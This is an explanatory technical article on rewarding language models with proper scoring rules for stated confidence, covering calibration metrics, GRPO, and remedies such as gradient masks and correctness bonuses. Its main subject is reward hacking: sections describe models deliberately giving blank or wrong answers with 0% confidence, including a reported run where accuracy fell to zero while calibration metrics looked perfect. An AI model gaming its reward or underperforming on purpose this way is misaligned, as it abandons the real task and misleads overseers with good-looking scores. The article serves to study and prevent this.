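# Reward hacking and training instability when language models are rewarded with scoring rules

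## Scoring rules as rewards for stated confidence

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the rule combines the 70% and whether it rained into a single number. A *proper* scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Statisticians have used such rules to judge weather forecasts since the 1950s. Since 2024, researchers have also used them as rewards when training large language models to answer questions and state accurately how likely their answers are to be right.

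Stated confidence helps readers decide which answers to check, since an answer marked "30%" is more likely to be wrong than one marked "90%" if the numbers are accurate. But training strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. With scoring rules, one form of reward hacking is to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence. A separate problem is that one of the two most popular rules has an unlimited penalty. Both problems follow from a small amount of mathematics.

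### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine, so it can give different responses to the same question. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy samples a response, a grader gives the response a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward responses more likely.

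Raw rewards are a poor guide, because a middling reward may be a triumph on a hard question and a failure on an easy one. Algorithms work instead with the *advantage*, the amount by which a response did better or worse than one would expect on that question. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 of them in that work, and takes the group's mean reward as the expectation. Response i, with reward rᵢ, then has the advantage

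Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the response receives this advantage, which makes the tokens more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a policy would get a question right 40% of the time if it made an honest attempt. It samples ten responses, four of them right, and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update makes everything in the right responses more likely, including the reasoning, the answer, the tone, and any remark about how sure the model is. A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the rest of the group, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from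 Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods need.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward breeds overconfidence

The grader in this example follows what *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calls the standard recipe for training reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so an honest attempt at the 40% question scores 0.4. "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that gives only 1 or 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. It also reports that nine of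 the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

The reward is also the same whether the policy attaches "40%" or "99%" to its answer. By itself, then, the reward encourages neither admitting doubt nor exaggerating confidence.

A 1-or-0 reward for correctness does push the policy to exaggerate its confidence in its sampling probabilities, which many researchers treat as a second measure of that confidence. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, answer A has a 40% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, and that the policy gives A with probability a and B otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.4a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.1a, which is largest at a = 1. Training therefore pushes the policy toward always giving A, even though A is wrong 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a 1-or-0 reward makes accuracy the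 objective and that one should expect an overconfident model.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with a correctness reward raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model expressed nearly the same confidence on every problem.

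### Measuring stated confidence

A *confidence report* is a model's stated probability q that its answer is correct or that some event will happen. *Calibration* means that these reports match actual frequencies, so 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. Formally, P(correct | q = x) = x for every x.

Calibration is usually measured by the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. A perfect score is 0. A second metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value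 of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report both measures for a model they trained with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model should have been uncertain about many questions. They asked it to state its confidence only during evaluation, not during training. The model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same ECE and AUROC. Its ECE would be the gap between 1 and 0.63, and its AUROC would be 0.50 because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

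On HotpotQA, RLVR improved ECE from the untrained model's 0.53, but accuracy also rose from 39.7%. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, RLVR worsened the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

A low ECE alone does not make confidence useful, however. For example, a model might answer fifty questions with 70% accuracy and another fifty with 10% accuracy, for an overall accuracy of 40%. If it reports 40% confidence on every question, its ECE is zero, but readers can't use its reports to tell which answers to trust (AUROC 0.5). If it reports 70% on the first fifty and 10% on the rest, its ECE is still zero, but its AUROC is about 0.81.

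Forecasters call the missing quality *sharpness*, meaning that forecasts are concentrated away from the average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecast that only repeats the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction but often not sharp. The same thing happens with language models. When Damani and colleagues fitted a linear predictor of correctness to the RLVR model's internal activations, they got a respectable ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of only 0.55.

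### Proper scoring rules

Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S(q, y) be the reward for reporting q when the outcome is y. If the true chance of being right is p, a report of q earns on average

E(q; p) = p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0).

The rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected reward than the true one, that is, if E(p; p) ≥ E(q; p) for every q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. Teaching calibration requires a strictly proper rule, because otherwise a false report can do as well as the true one. Under the plain correctness reward all reports tie, so *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts that reward as proper only in the weak sense.

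The *Brier score* is the squared difference between report and outcome, and as a reward it takes a minus sign: S(q, y) = −(q − y)². Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. On the 40% question, the average reward is −0.24 for an honest report, −0.33 for a report of 70%, and −0.60 for a report of 100%.

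The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q if the answer is right, ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the derivative of this with respect to q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The derivative is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected reward is highest at q = p. The log score is also strictly proper. On the 40% question, the expected reward is about −0.67 for an honest report, −1.42 for a report of 90% and −2.77 for a report of 99%. A report of 100% is a serious problem for training because its expected reward is minus infinity. The answer is sometimes wrong, and the logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero.

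Neither formula contains p, the true probability that a response is correct. That is a large part of their appeal as rewards, because nobody can observe p. Each response is either right or wrong, and p affects the reward only through the average over many responses. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) presents this as an advantage over ordinary supervised training, in which someone must first construct estimates of p for the model to imitate.

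A model usually reports its confidence as a numeral sampled as text, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it does not need to differentiate through that step. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to the numerals from 0 to 100 to compute a weighted average of the Brier penalty, and trains on that average directly.

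These rules are much older than language models. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the quadratic score in 1950. His version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it is twice as large as the one above. The log score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. In 1971, Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery gave the general theory its rigorous form in a report that became a standard journal article in 2007.

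### What honesty earns

The *honest expected reward* is the average reward of a model that has probability p of being right and reports exactly p. Setting q = p in the two expected values gives −p(1 − p) for the Brier score and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the log score, where 0 ln 0 counts as 0.

| Chance of being right, p | Brier, honest report | Log, honest report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
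| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both curves are convex, with a minimum at p = 0.5 and a maximum of 0 at both ends. A model that is certain to be wrong and reports zero confidence therefore receives the same reward as one that is certain to be right and reports full confidence. Raising a calibrated model's accuracy from 40% to 60% leaves its reward unchanged, and raising it from 40% to 50% slightly lowers the reward.

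The honest curve is convex under every proper scoring rule, not just the Brier and log scores. For any fixed report q, the expected reward E(q; p) is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, the honest curve touches each of these lines at p = q and never falls below any of them, so it is the upper edge of a family of straight lines and must be convex. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that every strictly convex curve generates a strictly proper rule. A strictly convex curve on an interval always has its maximum at an end. Because the Brier and log scores treat right and wrong symmetrically, their honest curves reach the same maximum at both ends.

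This shape is useful in forecasting because it rewards information. In the hundred-question example, the model that reports 40% throughout scores −0.24 per question under the Brier score. The model that distinguishes the 70% questions from the 10% questions scores −0.21 on the first half and −0.09 on the second, an average of −0.15. A strictly proper rule therefore rewards sharpness as well as calibration, while ECE rewards only calibration.

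### When the forecaster can change the odds

The classical guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot change p. A meteorologist chooses what probability of rain to announce but cannot affect whether it rains, and so can raise the expected score only by knowing more and reporting it truthfully. Some of the first uses of scoring rules as language-model rewards also met this condition. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They applied the log score to the forecast that a reader makes about a related question after reading the paragraph. What the model writes does not change the correct answer to that question.

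Bani-Harouni and colleagues scored the model's stated confidence with the log score, but they had the model produce its answer first, then froze the answer and trained only the confidence report. Here too, p is fixed before the reward is applied, so the guarantee holds. However, such training cannot improve the answers.

Damani and colleagues wanted to train accuracy and calibration together. Their policy writes its reasoning, answer and confidence report in one response, and the reward acts on all three. The policy can therefore raise its reward by changing its answer as well as its reported confidence. Suppose it has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If the scoring rule is the only reward, an honest attempt with a report of 40% earns −0.24 on average under the Brier score, or −0.67 under the log score. The policy can earn more, a score of 0 under either rule, by giving an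 answer that is sure to be wrong and honestly reporting 0% confidence.

Propriety doesn't rule this out, because it only compares different reports at the same p. Tan and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, called best effort, which requires the expected reward for honest reporting to rise as p rises. The Brier and log scores alone fail this condition for every p below one half.

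## Deliberate wrong answers with zero confidence

When a scoring rule is the only reward and the policy writes both the answer and the confidence report, the policy can earn the maximum reward of 0 by getting every question wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A correct answer with 100% confidence earns the same reward, but the policy can be certain of being right on few questions. It can make sure it is wrong on any question, because a blank answer and almost any text would be wrong. Even on a question that the policy would get right 90% of the time, a blank answer with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt with 90% confidence, which averages −0.09 under the Brier score and −0.33 under the log score.

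The Brier score's worst penalty is 1, while the log score's penalty has no limit, but this bound doesn't remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Under either rule, an answer that is certain to be wrong receives no penalty if the model reports 0% confidence. Adding 1 to every Brier reward, so that rewards run from 0 to 1, doesn't help either, because a blank answer with 0% confidence still earns the maximum of 1. Tan and colleagues therefore list both rules, used alone, as vulnerable to *confidence reward hacking*, their term for deliberately answering wrongly or abstaining, with low stated confidence, because doing so earns more reward than an honest attempt.

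### How training arrives at wrong answers

The wrong answers may look deliberate, but the policy doesn't need to plan them. Suppose it samples ten responses to a question that it gets right 40% of the time, and every response accurately reports 40% confidence. Under the Brier score, the four right responses receive −(0.4 − 1)² = −0.36 each, and the six wrong ones receive −(0.4)² = −0.16 each. The group's mean is −0.24, so the right responses score below the mean and the wrong ones score above it. The update therefore makes wrong answers more likely.

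The process also reinforces itself. If accuracy on the question falls to 20% and reported confidence falls with it, a right answer earns −0.64 and a wrong one −0.04, so wrong answers have a larger advantage than before. In general, a right answer reported with confidence q earns 2q − 1 more than a wrong answer reported with the same confidence, and this difference is negative whenever q is below 50%. Under the log score, the difference is ln(q / (1 − q)), which changes sign at the same point.

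Above 50%, the difference favors right answers, so a policy that is good at its task has some protection. But a blank answer with 0% confidence beats the average of any group of honest attempts, as long as the policy occasionally samples one. Leaving the answer blank is also the same behavior on every question, whereas the policy has to work out each right answer separately.

### A model that ended at zero accuracy

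Damani and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for their own method, which adds a correctness bonus. They started from the model they had already trained with RLVR on HotpotQA, which was right 63.0% of the time. They continued training with the Brier score as the only reward for content, applied to the whole response, including the reasoning and the answer.

Accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers and reported 0% confidence. It did the same on six datasets it had not trained on, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The starting model had averaged 53.9% accuracy on those six.

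Damani and colleagues call this behavior essentially the optimal policy for a calibration-only reward. They suggest that KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, might reduce the collapse, but they expect the pressure toward lower accuracy to remain. That seems right, because the penalty discourages the model from moving toward the blank answer but doesn't change the reward for giving it.

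### Why calibration metrics cannot reveal the failure

The collapsed model had perfect Brier and ECE scores of 0.00. (As a metric, the Brier score drops the minus sign, so lower is better.) Every answer falls into the lowest confidence bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0, so the gap that ECE measures is also 0. The model's confidence reports are also truthful, since it states that its answers are wrong and they are. AUROC is undefined because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and there are no right ones. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with their full method answered 62.1% of the questions correctly but had a worse Brier score of 0.21.

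The Brier score is misleading here because part of it depends on how hard the task is. Only the (q − p)² term of its expected value measures miscalibration. The other term, p(1 − p), is the same for everyone who forecasts the same day's weather, so comparing their scores is fair. But a policy that chooses its own answers can shrink that term by failing more often.

Models that make an honest effort can also get better Brier scores when they solve fewer problems. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the reward of Damani and colleagues. It solved 75.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a Brier score of 0.093. On recent problems from AIME, a much harder competition, it solved only 9.4%, but its Brier score improved to 0.052. Every calibration figure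 should therefore be reported with accuracy, because comparing the Brier scores of models with different accuracies does little to show which one is more honest.

### Training only the confidence report

One remedy is to use the calibration reward to train only the confidence report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues do this with a two-step method that freezes the answer first. In the second step, the model reads the question and the finished answer and generates only an integer from 0 to 10 as its confidence. The reward, a log score with clipped reports, applies only to those few tokens. The model could still score well on a blank answer by reporting zero confidence, but the reward doesn't train it to write blank answers.

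They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model's confidence scores were mostly 8 or higher before training and covered a much wider range afterwards. A separate classifier that uses the model's internal activations had a slightly better ECE (0.019) but a worse AUROC (0.82).

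Calibration transferred unevenly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On CommonsenseQA it barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Results also varied by model. The three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 still had an ECE of 0.148 on TriviaQA after training, down from 0.533.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar remedy on their collapsed baseline. Their model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty between the answer and the confidence report. When they used the Brier reward to train only the analysis and the report, the collapse no longer occurred. Accuracy was 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08, compared with an ECE of 0.37 for the starting model.

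The other two metrics are less encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.53 and a Brier score of 0.24. A model that was right 62% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would have an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of about 0.24 (0.62 × 0.38). The training had taught the model roughly how often it was right overall, but very little about which answers were likely to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that a model just trained with RLVR is a poor starting point because its outputs may have become too uniform. Their RLVR model reported confidence between 90% and 100% on almost all HotpotQA questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values that the policy samples. If the policy never reports 30% on a hopeless question, it can't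 learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward.

The other explanation is that training accuracy and calibration together gives each a useful signal about the other. Neither explanation is well established. The model of Bani-Harouni and colleagues also began by reporting mostly high confidence, and it learned to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The tasks also differ, since trivia questions test what a model remembers and HotpotQA tests how well it combines facts from the paragraphs it receives. Even the full method of Damani and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.69 on HotpotQA.

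### The gradient-conflict argument

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a theoretical reason for keeping the two rewards separate. It argues that, in an overconfident model, the parameter change that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration.

The argument concerns a single question. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with the response. Let A be the policy's accuracy on the question and C its average confidence. The argument assumes that C is greater than A, and that right responses tend to carry higher confidence, so that the covariance of R and φ is positive. To reduce C, training makes high-confidence responses rarer. Since those responses are right more often than the others, accuracy falls as well. In symbols, if ℓ(C, A) is the calibration loss, the inner product of the two improvement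 directions is

−(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ),

which is negative, because ∂ℓ/∂C is positive when the model is overconfident. (The inner product measures each change by its effect on the policy's output probabilities, and the formula assumes a policy flexible enough to adjust each response separately.)

The proof has a gap. The loss depends on A as well as C, and A changes with the parameters too, but the proof differentiates only through C. Take the squared loss ℓ = (C − A)². Including the missing term gives

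2(C − A) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)].

Because R is either 0 or 1, Cov(R, φ) equals Var(R) times the difference between average confidence on right responses and on wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict disappears because an overconfident model can also close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by getting more answers right.

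The original result holds if A is a fixed target, for example when the algorithm scores each response against the accuracy it has just measured for the group. It does not apply to the ordinary Brier reward, which scores each response against its own correctness. As shown above, that reward is higher for right answers when stated confidence is above 50% and higher for wrong answers when it is below. The conflict still exists under the Brier score, but it arises at low stated confidence, where the slide toward deliberate errors begins, and has no special connection with overconfidence.

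### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which doesn't depend on the proof. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. For each response, the algorithm computes one advantage from correctness and another from a calibration reward. A mask applies the first only to the tokens before the marker and the second only to the tokens after it. Unlike the two-step method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, DCPO uses the correctness reward to improve the answers in the same run that trains the confidence.

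Its calibration reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the group of eight responses to the same question. The group's accuracy is less noisy than a single result, but it is the same for all eight responses, so the policy can't learn from it alone to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

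Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the probability of a correct response and the group's accuracy are both 40%. The target is then 0.7 after a right answer and 0.2 after a wrong one. If the policy can't tell whether its answer is right, the report with the smallest expected absolute error is 0.2, the more common target. With squared error, the best report would be 0.4, which is both the average target and the true probability. If both figures are 70% instead, the best report under absolute error is 0.85. In theory, DCPO trains models to report too little confidence on hard questions and too much on easy ones. The method's optimality theorem avoids this problem by assuming a strictly proper rule, which the method does not use.

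In practice, DCPO did well. Qwen3-8B trained with it averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128 on five sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. GRPO with only a correctness reward reached 60.4% under its usual prompt, and 57.4%, with an ECE of 0.372, when the prompt also asked for a confidence report. The combined reward was therefore less than one point less accurate than GRPO with the same request, but the gap was larger on some tests. On the 2024 AIME problems, the combined reward gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with the confidence request and 41.6% for DCPO. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, the figures were 26.7%, 32.0% and 31.4%, respectively.

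DCPO differs from the combined reward in both its calibration target and its mask, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either. When an ablation removed the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. The separation clearly matters for DCPO's own reward. That reward scores responses partly against a group target, so it comes closer to the conditions of the conflict argument than the Brier score does.

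Pavlenko and colleagues built a similar method but kept the Brier score for the confidence and changed which reports are compared. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, but the confidence reports in a group follow different answers. Suppose half the answers are right and nearly all reports are 80%. An 80% report receives −0.04 after a right answer and −0.64 after a wrong one, so the mean is about −0.34. A 60% report after a right answer scores −0.16, which is well above the mean, so training would reinforce it even though it is worse than the other reports after right answers. They therefore compare reports after right answers only with each other, and do the same for reports after wrong answers. With a three-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this change raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.9% and cut ECE from 0.069 to 0.030.

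When they also combined the log score with a correctness bonus in a single reward, training frequently ended with the model refusing to answer and reporting very low confidence. When the log score trained only the confidence block, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% accuracy on MATH-500 with an ECE of 0.03. It learned more slowly than with the Brier score, reaching 69.7% accuracy after 512 training steps, compared with 75.1%. This is the most direct evidence that separation prevents the collapse, since both setups used the same scoring rule and differed only in which part of the output it trained.

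### A gradient mask for forecasting

A calibration reward can damage a model's reasoning even when the model cannot choose the outcome it forecasts. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state the probability that a team would win an American football game already in progress. The model cannot affect who wins, so deliberate errors are impossible. But when the model reasoned in words before forecasting, training on the forecast's Brier score turned the reasoning into what Singh and colleagues describe as incoherent arguments.

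They also found a single game's result too noisy as a target. A team with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten, and each loss rewards forecasts that were too low. They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model state a probability without reasoning or used a mask that blocks the gradient on the reasoning tokens. DCPO's mask still trains those tokens on correctness, whereas this one gives them no training signal.

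With direct prediction, a seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general model that had no special training. However, the stronger model and a simple estimator based on a table of past results both had the same Brier score as the smaller model. The mask's main benefit was that the reasoning continued to support the forecast that followed it.

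### What separation leaves open

Even when a mask separates tokens, an update that changes the confidence report can also change the next answer, because the same parameters produce all the tokens. These side effects have usually been small. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested other models, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 66.9% to 68.3% for Gemma-2-9B, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. The drop was larger in the DCPO ablations, where replacing on-policy calibration with off-policy training cut accuracy from 60.8% to 56.3%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes this to interference with reasoning the model had learned earlier.

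Such interference differs from reward hacking. Under a shared reward, a response that fails and reports 0% earns a high advantage, so training makes the failure itself more likely. With separate rewards, only the report earns that advantage. Accuracy may drift as a side effect, but the drift brings no extra reward, so ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring accuracy and stopping early, should work better.

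Separation also prevents the calibration reward from improving the answers. Better confidence estimates can still help afterwards, if a user samples several answers and weights each one's vote by its confidence. Pavlenko and colleagues found about the same gains from such voting whether they trained the model with separate advantages or with the combined reward. And separation needs a clear boundary between the answer and the confidence, which a paragraph that expresses doubt throughout doesn't have.

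That leaves the suggestion that training both together under one reward produces better calibration. The available comparisons are below.

| Source and test | When separate training of confidence took place | One combined reward: accuracy, ECE | Separate rewards: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | After accuracy training | 62.1%, 0.03 | 62.0%, 0.08 |
| Pavlenko and colleagues, 3B model, MATH-500 | Alongside accuracy training | 68.7%, 0.059 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
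| Pavlenko and colleagues, 7B model, MATH-500 | Alongside accuracy training | 75.0%, 0.043 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, five mathematics sets | Alongside accuracy training | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |

The combined reward has a clear calibration advantage only in the first row, where the separate version also started from an overconfident model. Pavlenko and colleagues provide the fairest test because they used the same data, settings and scoring rule for both versions. In their test, the separate rewards did at least as well on MATH-500, but the combined reward was better calibrated on the AIME problems (ECE of 0.092 versus 0.126). Learning to answer and to judge the answers at the same time may well help, but little evidence suggests that the calibration reward has to be applied to the answer itself.

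## How large the reward for a correct answer must be

Masks and separate advantages stop the scoring rule from training the answer. Deliberate errors can also be prevented by keeping one reward for the whole response and adding a *correctness bonus*, an extra reward for a right answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds a bonus to stop a model from earning its confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% in an ablation without such a bonus.

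If the bonus for a correct answer is too small, the policy can still earn more reward on hard questions by answering wrong on purpose. With the log score, no fixed bonus is large enough to prevent this.

### The smallest sufficient bonus

Suppose a right answer earns a bonus of λ on top of the scoring rule. It is convenient to write the rule as a penalty, L(q, y) = −S(q, y), so that the Brier penalty is (q − y)². The honest expected reward is then

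V(p) = λp − p·L(p, 1) − (1 − p)·L(p, 0).

If V never falls as p rises from 0 to 1, the policy can't gain by making itself less likely to be right. Differentiating gives

V′(p) = λ − [L(p, 1) − L(p, 0)] − [p·L′(p, 1) + (1 − p)·L′(p, 0)],

where L′ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the report. The last bracket is zero, because under a proper rule the expected penalty is smallest at the honest report, and a derivative vanishes at a minimum. That leaves

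V′(p) = λ − [L(p, 1) − L(p, 0)],

which must never be negative. Damani and colleagues state the same condition, although their published proof has a sign error and loses λ in its last line.

The slope V′(p) is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong answer with the same report p. The bonus must therefore be at least the largest amount by which the scoring rule alone rewards a wrong answer more than a right one.

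For the Brier score, that amount is 1 − 2p. It is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so λ must be at least 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 when p is 10%, 4.6 when p is 1%, and 6.9 when p is 0.1%. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

A model earns more from a deliberate error than from an honest attempt when its chance of being right is below the *break-even probability*. A larger bonus for a correct answer lowers this probability. Under the log score, it is about 65% with a bonus of 1, 31% with a bonus of 2, and 2% with a bonus of 5.

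The bonus doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because its expected value, λp, doesn't depend on the report. The incentive to fail depends on the size of the bonus relative to the weight on the scoring rule. Doubling the weight on the Brier score has the same effect on incentives as halving the bonus, so a developer who doubles the weight in the hope of better calibration brings back the incentive to fail.

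### Three rewards with a bonus of 1

With λ = 1, the honest expected reward under the Brier score is p − p(1 − p) = p². Under the log score it is p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = 0.5. Doubling the weight of the Brier score changes its honest expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

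| Chance of being right, p | Brier | Log | Double-weight Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Brier column rises over the whole range of p. The log column falls to a minimum of −0.31 near p = 0.27 and returns to zero at about p = 0.648, its break-even probability. The double-weight Brier column reaches its minimum at p = 0.25 and breaks even at p = 0.5.

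On the 40% question, an honest attempt earns 0.16 under the Brier score, −0.27 under the log score, and −0.08 under the double-weight Brier score. A blank answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all three. The policy should therefore attempt the question under the Brier score and fail on purpose under the other two.

Training can reinforce a blank response with 0% confidence only if the policy samples one. Suppose the policy instead samples ten honest responses to the 40% question, all reporting 40% confidence, under the log score with the bonus. Each right answer earns 1 + ln 0.4, or about 0.08, and each wrong one earns ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The update therefore favors right answers, even though a blank response would earn 0, which is 0.27 more than an honest attempt earns on average.

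When reports fall below the minimum of the curve, which is at 27% for the log score and 25% for the double-weight Brier score, wrong answers earn more than right ones with the same report. The policy then slides toward zero accuracy in small steps, without needing that piece of luck, as it does below 50% when there is no bonus.

With a bonus of exactly 1, the policy never gains by failing, but the Brier reward gives it little incentive to improve on hard questions. The slope of the expected reward is 2p, where p is the chance of being right, so it is close to zero when p is small. Raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a plain correctness reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. This weak incentive might be one reason why the combined reward did worse than a correctness reward on the AIME problems in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*.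 A bonus λ above 1 would help, since the slope is then 2p + λ − 1, but calibration would make up a smaller share of the reward.

### Checking the reward at zero confidence

Tan and colleagues generalize the condition to cases where the reward for a right answer can vary with the reported confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair (f, g) *non-hackable* if it is proper and the expected reward for honest reporting never falls as p rises.

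They prove that a proper reward is non-hackable exactly when f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. The slope of the honest expected reward at p is f(p) − g(p), by the same calculation as above. Under any proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so this slope is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every other report as well.

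| Reward | Right answer, near 0% | Wrong answer, near 0% | Lowest possible reward | Non-hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Brier, bonus of 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Double-weight Brier, bonus of 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Log, bonus of 1 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | No |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0 | 0 | −∞ | Yes |

The rule in the last row gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, but the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly always rises with that confidence. On the 40% question, it is about 0.09.

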